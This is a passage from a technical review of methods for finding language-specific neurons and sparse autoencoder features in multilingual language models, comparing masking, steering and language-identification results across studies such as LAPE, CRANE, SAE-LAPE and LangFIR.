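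A LAPE neuron can be specific to more than one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which extends LAPE to SAE features, points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. Verma and colleagues use the more cautious term "language-associated". Sharing is common. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, or about 1.5 languages per neuron. The result also depends on which languages the researcher includes, so a neuron that responds to both Spanish and Portuguese would appear specific to Spanish alone in a test without Portuguese.

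### The 2024 masking results

The early results come from models that are now old. Tang and colleagues mainly studied the base versions of LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (about 352,000, 553,000 and 2.29 million neurons) and BLOOM at 7.1 billion (492,000 neurons). They chose base models so that instruction tuning would not affect the results. For each language they used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

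In LLaMA-2 70B, the second layer has roughly 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last ones convert that representation back into words. In support of this, translations of the same text have the most similar representations in the middle layers, where language-specific neurons are rarest.

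BLOOM only partly fits this pattern, because its specialised neurons are concentrated at the end of the model but not at the beginning. The counts for its first nine layers add up to five across all languages, compared with 1,837 for the last layer alone. A layer with few specialised neurons can still contain information about the language, as Martins and Dunn's probes of the middle layers showed.

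Tang and colleagues masked the neurons by setting them to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Masking one language's neurons raised perplexity mostly in that language. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, which share about a quarter of their neurons. Masking the neurons of either one also raised perplexity in the other.

The generated answers show less separation between languages. LLaMA-2 70B answered open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Masking the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while masking random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. In one example, the masked model answered a question in simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English. Masking the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but masking the Spanish neurons lowered it almost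 as far, to 2.57. The French score fell to 3.10 with the Indonesian neurons masked, 3.19 with the Vietnamese, 3.56 with the Chinese and 3.69 with the Japanese. Masking neurons for other languages in Latin script thus damaged French more than masking the Chinese or Japanese neurons, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to script or shared vocabulary.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a language detector. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged the neuron's values over each text and ranked the texts by that average. If a neuron detects German well, the German texts rank at the top. They scored this with average precision. For each German text in the ranking, they computed the share of texts up to and including that point that are German, then averaged these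 shares. For example, if the only two German texts rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83.

They selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores for each language and the 1,000 with the lowest. A neuron whose activation is lower on every German text than on any other text identifies German as reliably as one whose activation is always higher. LAPE selects neurons with low scores, so it would miss a neuron like this. A neuron that is always inactive on one of seven languages and equally active on the other six scores $\ln 6$, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95.

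Kojima and colleagues studied base versions of XGLM (564 million to 2.9 billion parameters), BLOOM (560 million to 3 billion) and Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion). They count between 221,184 neurons in the smallest models and 2,129,920 in the largest. Their total for Llama 2 7B is almost four times that of Tang and colleagues. This total matches the number of outputs from every linear map in every layer, including those in attention, so their "neurons" are a broader class than the feed-forward coordinates in LAPE.

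They too found the selected neurons mostly in the first and last few layers. In XGLM-564M, no two languages shared more than 93 of their 2,000 neurons, under 5%. Two random sets of that size would share about 18, so there is some overlap beyond chance. The method also keeps overlap low, because when looking for Spanish neurons, for example, it counts French text as a negative example and so penalises any neuron that activates strongly on both.

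To test whether the selected neurons causally affect output language, Kojima and colleagues fixed them at their median values for the target language and had the models generate text without a prompt. The share of texts in the target language, averaged over six languages, rose from 9.3% to 88.3% in XGLM-564M and from 12.3% to 92.7% in BLOOM-1b7, but only from 14.5% to 35.7% in Llama2-7B. The lowest-ranked neurons were important to this effect. For Chinese in BLOOM-1b7, fixing only the bottom 1,000 neurons produced Chinese in 89% of texts, compared with 1% for the top 1,000 alone and 90% for both groups together.

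When the prompt named a specific language, the model usually used it even if these neurons were set for another language. When the prompt asked Llama2-7B to translate into "a target language", fixing the German neurons at values typical for German raised the share of German output from 0% to 66%. When the prompt asked for Japanese, the share rose only to 2%. Chinese was the exception, as fixing its neurons turned 96% of the requested Japanese translations into Chinese. Fixing neurons this way can also impair the model's use of the language. When the prompt asked for German, fixing the German neurons lowered the BLEU score for translation quality from 32.8 to 24.4.

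The third method from 2024 measures a neuron's effect instead of its activity. Parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), from *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), defines a neuron as one row or column of a parameter matrix, in attention or the feed-forward block. The importance of neuron $N$ in layer $i$ for a document $c$ is the change in the layer's output when the neuron is switched off:

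$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \left\| T_i^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \right\|_2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the layer's input, $T_i$ is the layer, and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ is the layer without the neuron. A language's neurons are those that are important for every document in that language. A neuron that is important for every document in every language also meets this condition, so the researcher still has to compare languages.

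A feed-forward block's output is a sum of vectors, $\sum_j a_j\mathbf{w}_j$, so removing neuron $j$ at one token changes the output by exactly $a_j\mathbf{w}_j$, and the formula gives the neuron an importance of $|a_j|\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\|$. This counts large negative values of $a_j$, which LAPE ignores. But it measures only the size of a change within one layer, and later layers may respond to that change strongly or not at all.

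### Using the whole distribution of values

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces LAPE's yes-or-no measure of activity with a comparison of all the values a neuron takes. For example, a neuron's activation might be around 2 on Japanese text and around 0.5 on all other text. LAPE would give this neuron the worst possible score because its activation is always above zero, even though its values perfectly separate Japanese from the other languages.

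The method first uses a histogram to estimate $g_{j,k}(v)$, the distribution of neuron $j$'s values in language $k$. For every pair of languages $k$ and $m$ it then computes the area that the two distributions share:

$$O_j(k,m) = \int \min\{g_{j,k}(v),\; g_{j,m}(v)\}\,dv.$$

An overlap of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means the neuron's value is always enough to tell which of the two languages the input is in. Suppose the values are sorted into three bins. For German, 5% are low, 15% are middling and 80% are high. For English, 70% are low, 20% are middling and 10% are high. Adding the smaller share from each bin gives an overlap of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30.

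Next, the method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set. The method selects the neuron if the largest overlap between the groups is below a threshold chosen to admit the lowest 1% of neurons (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B). A neuron with one language in its set is a single-language neuron, and any other is a multi-language neuron.

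The tests cover the same seven languages that Tang and colleagues used, mainly in the base models Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B-Base. The main masking procedure, mean-patching, is also new. It replaces a neuron's value with its average over the other languages instead of with zero. The next table shows how much the average negative log-likelihood per token on Wikipedia text rose for each language in Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers masked that language's single-language neurons. A rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

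| Language | Neurons: LAPE | Neurons: overlap | Zeroing: LAPE | Zeroing: overlap | Mean-patching: LAPE | Mean-patching: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
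| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |

The paper reports that its overlap method does up to 4.9 times more on-target damage per neuron than LAPE. This figure comes from mean-patching and averages the damage per neuron in each of the seven languages. The same calculation with zeroing gives about 2.4 times. Total damage under zeroing is slightly lower than with LAPE (2.61 against 2.84, summed over the languages), but the overlap method uses a third fewer neurons. It is still better per neuron, though much of its advantage depends on the masking method.

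About 70% of the neurons that respond only to English have a negative average activation on English text. The average for the whole group is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages, so setting these neurons to zero barely changes their activations on English text. LAPE cannot find neurons distinguished by low activation, and masking the 61 English neurons it does find has practically no effect with either kind of masking. Tang and colleagues also found far fewer neurons for English than for other languages in LLaMA-2 70B (836, against about 5,000 to 6,000) and guessed that a dominant language needs fewer. The overlap results suggest instead that LAPE missed many English neurons.

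Mean-patching, however, replaces the English value with a typical foreign one, so the damage may come from pushing the model towards another language. The paper's steering test supports this reading. To switch from English to another language, the researchers patched a group of English neurons and set the target language's neurons to their usual values for that language. The output was in the target language 75% of the time when they patched the English neurons with negative averages, compared with 15% for those with positive averages and 1% for LAPE's. The negative neurons evidently help control whether the model stays in English, but the zeroing result of 0.011 is evidence against English text depending on their activity.

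Mean-patching moves the selected neurons a long way, by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. To check whether moving any neurons that far would do damage, the researchers moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The average damage was 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and was no greater for the target language than for the others.

The weak Chinese result comes from the division into single-language and multi-language neurons. Of the neurons that the overlap method associates with Chinese, 93.3% are shared by several languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. Patching the 232 neurons shared by that pair caused damage of 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. This fits the overlap that Tang and colleagues found, and the work of Kojima and colleagues, who turned Japanese translations into Chinese. A researcher who looked only at single-language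 neurons would wrongly conclude that this model has almost no neurons for Chinese.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching each language's own neurons also lowered accuracy on tasks. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the average loss across the target languages was 4.94 points with the overlap method and 2.75 with LAPE. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 9.44 points with the overlap method and 6.96 with LAPE. LAPE caused a larger loss on MGSM in Japanese, 23.6 points against 15.2, but it used 871 neurons and the overlap method used 247.

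LAPE's results also depend on which value inside the neuron it measures. In Llama and similar models, each feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a second signal, and passes on the product. LAPE uses the sign of the gate. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign gives nearly the same entropy for every neuron. Selecting neurons by the product while still patching the gate lowered the ratio of on-target to off-target damage in Llama-3.1-8B from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method.

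The paper repeats the main test on one instruction-tuned model, Aya-23-8B. Average on-target damage on Wikipedia text was 1.574 with the overlap method and 0.277 with LAPE, and the results for Chinese were again weak. The overlap method therefore works on a tuned model. Because Aya-23 has no public base checkpoint, the result cannot show whether tuning created, moved or preserved these neurons.

### Selecting neurons by relevance

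Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that even a neuron with a very clear preference for one language may not be necessary for that language. They therefore start from the model's output and use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and each neuron receives a relevance score for each text.

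To find Vietnamese neurons, for example, CRANE looks at how a neuron's relevance $R$ varies over Vietnamese texts and computes the kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It normalises these values within each layer and selects neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others.

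Kurtosis is an odd choice for this purpose because it is high when a few texts have extreme values. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while a neuron with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. A neuron that mattered about equally in every Vietnamese sentence would not stand out. Dividing all the relevance values by 100 also leaves kurtosis unchanged, so a neuron with very low relevance can still score high. LAPE needs an activity filter for the same reason. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidate neurons and rely on masking to show whether they matter.

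They masked neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Base by setting them to zero and tested the model on a different multiple-choice benchmark for each language. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Masked neurons | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) | Belebele (Vietnamese) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
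| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| Random, same number as English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, same number as Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, same number as Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

LangSpec-F1, Le and Li's summary score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the target language's accuracy loss divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in any other language. Recall is the target language's loss divided by its original accuracy. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, the losses are 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, so precision is 0.58, recall is 0.40 and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47.

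CRANE's English and Vietnamese neurons clearly matter more than random ones. The results for its Chinese neurons do not support the paper's claim of consistent gains. Masking them lowered scores by 1.6 points in Chinese, 2.1 in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese, and masking random neurons lowered the Chinese score more.

The Vietnamese neurons are also less selective than their score suggests. All three benchmarks have four answer options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Masking these neurons removed all of the accuracy above 25% in Vietnamese, about two-thirds of it in Chinese, and half in English. Each language was tested on a different benchmark, so some of the difference may come from the type of task (reading comprehension or exam questions) rather than the language.

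LAPE did worse than random masking for all three languages. It did little better on open-ended questions, where masking the Chinese neurons it had selected raised the Chinese score slightly, from 2.37 to 2.67. Tang and colleagues had found a large loss on a similar test, but they used the 70-billion-parameter model. Le and Li also masked CRANE's neurons in the chat version of the model and found that part of the effect remained.

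### Neurons in a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for neurons that contribute to particular answers, without first selecting neurons by language. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words in each of nine languages (54 prompts) and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then checked how well each neuron's contribution separated the prompts in one language from the rest.

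Hundreds of neurons separated one language from the others almost perfectly. They appeared at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language. They suggest that different neurons may handle different aspects of producing a language, such as words of a particular part of speech.

Single neurons in this model can have strong effects. In a test on the capitals of US states, scaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. In the language test, the largest contribution came from a neuron in the last layer, which accounted for about 24% of the output score on Hindi prompts and none of it on prompts in other languages. Most of the other leading neurons contributed between 1% and 5%.

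Each language has only six prompts, so some of these neurons may respond to the prompts' wording rather than the language. The automatic description of one leading English neuron mentions tokens for "Answer", a word in the prompt template. The description of a leading German neuron mentions "Ant", perhaps from *Antwort*, the German for "answer".

### Selectivity, importance and superposition

The overlap study tests most directly whether selectivity predicts causal importance, because it separates the neurons that LAPE alone selects from those that both methods select. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE alone selected 3,598 neurons, 78% of its total. Patching them caused an average damage of 0.103 to the target language, about five times the damage to other languages. Patching the 989 neurons that both methods selected caused more than twice as much damage to the target language, about 200 times the damage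 to other languages. Most neurons with a low LAPE score therefore have little causal importance for their language, and low entropy alone is a poor guide to which neurons matter. A clear separation between whole distributions is a better guide, at least for groups of neurons and under mean-patching.

Superposition makes masking harder to interpret in both directions. Suppose a language signal of strength $s$ lies along a direction with equal weight on $m$ neurons. Setting $q$ of them to zero leaves

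$$s\left(1-\frac{q}{m}\right)$$

of the signal along that direction. If the signal covers 1,000 neurons and the researcher masks 100, 90% of it survives. A small effect from masking therefore cannot show that the model doesn't need the signal. Conversely, masking also removes whatever else the neurons carry. CRANE's losses outside the target language could have this cause, though the neurons might also belong to computations that all the languages genuinely share.

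Superposition also affects selection. If a neuron is active on German and also on some unrelated subject in every language, its activation probabilities will be fairly even across languages, and LAPE will miss it even if it is important for German. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B whose value is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Zeroing this neuron would remove both signals, but a score based on positive values would detect only the English one.

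Neurons can still be useful for interpretation despite these problems. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost completely. Neurons did as well as SAE features, without any reconstruction error. But the comparison used only English sentences, so it doesn't show which of the two gives the cleaner account of language.

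## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to one language

A sparse autoencoder can assign a single feature to a signal that superposition spreads over many neurons, which should make language signals easier to isolate. But training doesn't label the features, so a researcher needs a selection rule to find the French ones among tens of thousands. The rules in use can give different results for whether a given feature counts as French.

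### Ranking by mean activation

Deng and colleagues ran the first 100 sentences of their ten-language FLORES-200 subset through three base models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They encoded the residual stream with the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in each language. If $\mu_s^L$ is the mean for feature $s$ in language $L$ and there are $K$ languages, the feature's score is

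$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I\neq L}\mu_s^I,$$

the mean in the target language minus the average of the means in the others. They then sorted the features by this score for each language and treated the top few as language-specific. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four features for each language scored well above an arbitrary feature, and in most languages the first was far ahead of the rest. The method has no threshold, so it gives an order instead of a count. Every layer has a top French feature, even if that feature is barely French.

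Because the score averages over the other languages, a strong response to one of them lowers a feature's score very little. Suppose a test has four languages, and a feature has means of 8 on French, 5 on Spanish and 0 on the other two. Its French score is 8 − 5/3 = 6.33. A feature that responds only to French, with a mean of 6, scores 6 and ranks below it.

Adding languages makes this worse because each of the other languages then counts for less in the average. With ten languages, the mixed feature scores 7.44 for French and 4.11 for Spanish, which could put it near the top of both languages' rankings. Deng and colleagues found a similar overlap in Gemma 2 2B. In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features. They say this is why removing French features also affects Spanish in some layers. Subtracting the highest mean among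 the other languages, instead of their average, would give the mixed feature a score of 3 and the pure feature a score of 6.

The score also depends on the size of the activations. A feature with a mean activation of 107 on French and 100 on every other language scores 7, more than either feature in the example, although it hardly distinguishes French from the other languages.

### Counting how often a feature is active

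SAE-LAPE, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looks at how often a feature is active and ignores how strongly. It starts from the same activation probabilities as LAPE, but the researchers could not reuse LAPE's activity filter. SAE features are so sparse that the 95th percentile of their activation probabilities was only 0.0007, and a threshold that low would exclude almost nothing. They replaced the filter with three rules:

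1. In at least one language, the feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples.
2. The feature belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its highest.
3. The feature is language-specific if it belongs to only one language.

A feature that is active on 40% of French tokens and 25% of Spanish tokens counts as shared, because the Spanish rate is more than half the French rate. If it were active on only 15% of Spanish tokens, it would count as specific to French.

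The autoencoders for the main model, Llama 3.2 1B, keep at most 32 of 131,072 features at each token, so the average feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens. A feature for one French word cannot reach the first rule's 10% threshold, even if it is active only on French text, so SAE-LAPE finds only broad features.

The second rule is lenient because it compares the top language with each other language separately, not with all of them combined. A feature could be active on 20% of English tokens and 9% of the tokens in each of 14 other languages and still count as English. One selected English feature, number 5889 in layer 15, has an entropy of 1.90, about the same as a feature equally active on six or seven languages. The original LAPE has a limit on entropy, which would exclude features like this.

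### Filtering with random tokens

Both of these methods need text in several languages. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, use text in the target language only. They take 100 sentences, say in Portuguese, and for each one generate a sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. They run both sets through the model and the autoencoder and note which features are active anywhere in each sequence. With their default setting, the features active in every Portuguese sentence form the set $S_{\text{lang}}$, and those active in every random sequence form $S_{\text{rand}}$. The language-specific features are the ones in the first set but not the second:

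$$S_{\text{spec}} = S_{\text{lang}} \setminus S_{\text{rand}}.$$

The filter is needed because most features that are active in every Portuguese sentence have nothing to do with Portuguese. In layer 18 of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one feature is active on about 88% of all text, and another responds to headings and punctuation. Random tokens also activate such features. At the layer that Wong and colleagues mainly studied, the filter removed nearly all candidates, typically leaving fewer than five per language. These counts stabilized after about 100 sentences and changed little for any frequency threshold of 80% or more.

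The procedure uses no other language, so it does not filter out features that Portuguese shares with Spanish. As a check, Wong and colleagues measured the top feature for each of five languages (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese) on text in all five, and found that each feature was strongly active only on text in its own language. This is good evidence that the features are selective, but Portuguese was the only Romance language tested and Polish the only Slavic one, so a general Romance feature would have looked specific to Portuguese.

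The three methods could therefore give different results for the mixed French–Spanish feature in the earlier example. Difference in means ranks it first for French. SAE-LAPE classifies it as shared if its Spanish activation rate is at least half its French rate. LangFIR would classify it as specific to French, and separately to Spanish, if it was active in every sentence of both languages and inactive in at least one random sequence.

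### How many features there are

The published counts look very different:

| Procedure | Checkpoint | Activations | Features searched | Languages | Language-specific features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-LAPE | Llama 3.2 1B, base | Feed-forward outputs, all 16 layers | About 2.1 million | 15 | 540 |
| LangFIR | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Residual stream, one layer at a time | 32,768 | 5 | Typically fewer than 5 per language |
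| Share of activity | Tiny Aya Global, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, layer 28 | 16,384 | 61 | 226 |

Much of the difference arises because the counts cover different amounts of the model. SAE-LAPE's 540 features average 2.3 per language in each layer, and the 226 that Cohere Labs found in Tiny Aya Global average 3.7 per language, so all three counts are of the same order of magnitude. But the selection rules would not pick out the same features, and the averages hide large differences between languages.

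Two million is also a misleading denominator for the share of features that SAE-LAPE identifies as language-specific. If at most 32 of a layer's features are active at each token, fewer than 320 of them can be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens. Only 1,043 features in the whole model pass the first rule for any of the 15 languages. Of these, 540 (about half) are specific to one language and 503 are shared. Cohere Labs classified nearly every feature in its dictionary, including rare ones, and found that only 1.4% were language-specific.

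The autoencoder's training text also affects the number of features specific to each language. The text for the Llama 3.2 1B autoencoders was 74% English, with smaller amounts of German, Spanish, French and Italian. Surprisingly, these five languages have fewer specific features than the other ten, according to the SAE-LAPE paper. Spanish has 5 and German has 13, compared with 26 for Russian and 37 for Vietnamese.

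Feature splitting is a likely explanation. An autoencoder trained on a lot of Spanish can divide the language among many narrow features, none of which needs to be active in 98% of Spanish sentences. The same autoencoder, trained on little Vietnamese, has to cover that language with broader features, which are the kind SAE-LAPE selects. If this is right, a high count may reflect a coarse dictionary and is weak evidence of how richly the model represents the language.

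### Irish and the activation-density gap

Cohere Labs classified the Tiny Aya features by how their activity is distributed across languages and scripts. A feature is language-specific if at least 60% of its activity is in one language, and script-specific if at least half is in one writing system. It is universal if its activity is spread widely across scripts, and mixed if it fits none of these descriptions. Tiny Aya Global has 226 language-specific features, 975 script-specific ones (6%), 12,504 universal ones (76%) and 2,640 mixed ones (16%). Script-specific features outnumber language-specific ones by more than four to one, which fits Verma and colleagues' finding that many units that appear language-specific depend on script.

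The first version of this count included 941 language-specific features, 752 of them Irish. Cohere Labs traced this to activation density, the average number of features active at each token, which is about 645 for Irish and 398 for Welsh, the next highest language. Because so many features are active on Irish text, Irish accounts for a large share of many features' total activity, even if those features have little to do with Irish.

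Suppose a feature is active on 6% of Irish tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of three other languages. Irish has 6/9 of its activity, or 67%, so the feature counts as Irish. The correction is to give every language the same total amount of activity before computing the shares. If the other three languages have densities of 150, the Irish share becomes

$$\frac{6/645}{6/645 + 3\times(1/150)} \approx 0.32,$$

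and the feature is no longer language-specific.

The correction reduced the Irish total from 752 to 93, which is still 41% of the 226 features. Irish and Welsh together have 52%, while 40 of the 61 languages have one specific feature or none. A feature that is active only on Irish keeps an Irish share of 100% whatever the densities are, so the correction cannot remove it. Some of the 93 may well be true Irish features, but the average of 3.7 features per language is typical of hardly any language, and it falls to 2.2 without Irish.

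Even without Irish and Welsh, density ranges from about 90 active features per token for Gujarati to 218 for Yoruba and Malagasy. Cohere Labs checked whether tokenisation explained this variation, since words in some languages break into many more pieces than in others. Across the 61 languages, the rank correlation between density and fragmentation was −0.16, so the more fragmented languages had, if anything, slightly fewer active features per token.

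This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But counting per character instead gives about 74 active features for Gujarati, 30 for most European languages and 223 for Irish. Only Irish is high on both measures. The ranking of the other languages changes so much with the unit of text that it is weak evidence about how the model represents them.

The density gap can appear because the thresholds in Cohere Labs' autoencoders let the number of active features vary, which a strict TopK autoencoder would not allow. A dense code could mean that the model represents Irish in more detail, or that the autoencoder can reconstruct the model's activations on Irish text only by combining many weak features. The autoencoder explains about 95% of the variance in Tiny Aya Global's activations, but this is an average over languages, and the fit for Irish could be much worse.

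### Where the features are in the network

In Llama 3.2 1B, most of SAE-LAPE's language-specific features are in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages are distributed similarly, while those shared by nine or more are mostly in the early and middle layers. The SAE-LAPE paper takes this as support for Tang and colleagues' idea that languages share a representation between the first layers and the last.

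In Llama-3.1-8B, Wong and colleagues found the most language-specific features in the earliest and latest layers and fewer in between. This agrees with SAE-LAPE's results for the late layers but not the early ones, possibly because the two studies used different activations. SAE-LAPE's autoencoders take as input only what each feed-forward block adds, while Wong and colleagues used the whole residual stream. In the early layers, that stream still consists largely of the token embeddings, which already identify the language.

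Wong and colleagues also found that features in late layers activate much more strongly than those in early layers, and concluded that language-specific information is concentrated late in the network. Activation strength alone is weak evidence for this, because residual-stream vectors tend to get longer as each layer adds to them. A feature could therefore have larger values in a late layer without carrying more information.

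### What the features respond to

Deng and colleagues' code-switching test is the main evidence that these features respond to more than individual tokens. Putting Spanish text before a French or Korean noun made the Spanish feature more active on that noun. The effect was larger in deep layers than in shallow ones and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, but the feature was always less active than on a Spanish noun in the same position. The feature therefore seems to respond to both the word and its context.

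The test uses only five sentences per language. Adding the beginning also changes two things at once, because the noun gains a Spanish context and is no longer the first word of the text. Martins and Dunn avoided this second problem in their work on hidden states by comparing Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences placed before the same string.

The SAE-LAPE study used GPT-4.1 to explain what each feature represents, based on the 40 passages that activated it most. A language model then used the explanation to predict which of 100 other passages, half of which did activate the feature, would do so. It judged whole sentences in one version of the test and highlighted words in the other. Median accuracy was 0.75 for sentences and 0.76 for words, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the sentence test, explanations averaged 0.86 for German features and 0.82 for French, but only 0.61 for Chinese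 and 0.59 for English.

Most of the explanations describe grammar. Features in early layers tend to respond to word endings and function words, those in middle layers to phrases, and those in late layers to sentence structure and style. Other explanations describe culture or geography. According to these explanations, two Korean features detect King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, a Thai feature detects the word "Thailand", and a Portuguese feature detects "Brazil".

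These cultural labels cannot fully describe the features, because SAE-LAPE only selects features that are active in at least 98% of a language's examples, and few Korean sentences mention King Sejong. The explanations fit the strongest activations but miss nearly all the others. One of the two King Sejong features is active on about 27% of all Korean tokens, and its explanation correctly identified only 4% of the sentences that activated it. The explanation for the other feature identified 6%.

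Many of those strongest activations are on text in languages other than Korean. For one of the two features, some are on Italian, Spanish, French and English sentences about King Sejong or his alphabet. The feature apparently responds weakly to Korean in general and strongly to Korea as a subject in any language. SAE-LAPE counts how often a feature is active, so it detects only the response to Korean in general.

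Other features have similar mismatches. A "Turkish" feature in layer 10 responds most strongly to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one in layer 8 responds most strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words. Cohere Labs had the same problem with automatic labels for Tiny Aya, where a supposed Japanese politeness feature activated most strongly on a Tamil token. Its researchers therefore highlight only labels they checked by hand, such as one for a feature that responds to Nepali verb endings.

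The SAE-LAPE paper also multiplies each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, to see which output tokens the feature makes more likely. A French feature in layer 5 promotes "France", "Antoine" and "Quebec", but also the Korean and Chinese words for France. A German feature in layer 14 promotes *und* and *oder* ("and" and "or"), as well as *och* and *og*, the Scandinavian words for "and". The French feature seems to be about France as much as French, and the German feature about conjunctions in several Germanic languages. For many other features, the top tokens have no obvious pattern. Features in deeper layers promote words of their own language more consistently, as expected, since fewer layers remain to transform their output.

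### Identifying languages from active features

If the features track languages, counting them should identify a text's language. The SAE-LAPE paper tested this on WiLI-2018, a collection of short texts labelled by language. The predicted language was the one with the most active features, summed over all tokens and layers. With features from Llama 3.2 1B, this method did slightly worse than fastText, a standard text classifier, and much better than the same method with LAPE neurons.

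The results for the two base Gemma 2 models were mixed:

| Model | SAE features | Neurons | fastText | English texts identified by SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% | 0% |

English accounts for the whole gap between the features and fastText in Gemma 2 9B. Across the other 14 languages, the features averaged 98.2% and fastText 98.1%. The published precision and recall figures imply that the method labelled at least 86% of the English texts as Turkish.

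The SAE-LAPE paper suggests two explanations for the Gemma models' low Turkish scores, and a bias towards languages with more specific features fits better than limited ability in Turkish. With Gemma 2 9B, the method recognised every Turkish text, and the Turkish score was low only because so many English texts were also labelled Turkish. English has the fewest specific features of the 15 languages in both Gemma models.

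The lenient second rule of SAE-LAPE makes this bias possible. Suppose Turkish has 40 features, each active on 20% of Turkish tokens and 9% of English ones, while English has three features, each active on 30% of English tokens. An English text then averages 3.6 active Turkish features per token and only 0.9 active English ones. Dividing each language's total by its usual value on text in that language might fix much of this bias.

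The same bias can affect texts that mix languages. With Llama 3.2 1B, the method labelled a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girja as Russian. The sentence gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and one Russian feature in layer 10 was active on both versions. The model also has twice as many Russian features as German ones.

As with the probes, good results here could come from vocabulary and script alone.

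### Why English is different

English gives unusual results under all three procedures. Deng and colleagues left it out of their later experiments because it often differs from other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wong and colleagues found fewer features for English than for the other languages, and the top one had a mean activation close to zero. Ablating the English features had almost no effect. There may be several reasons for this.

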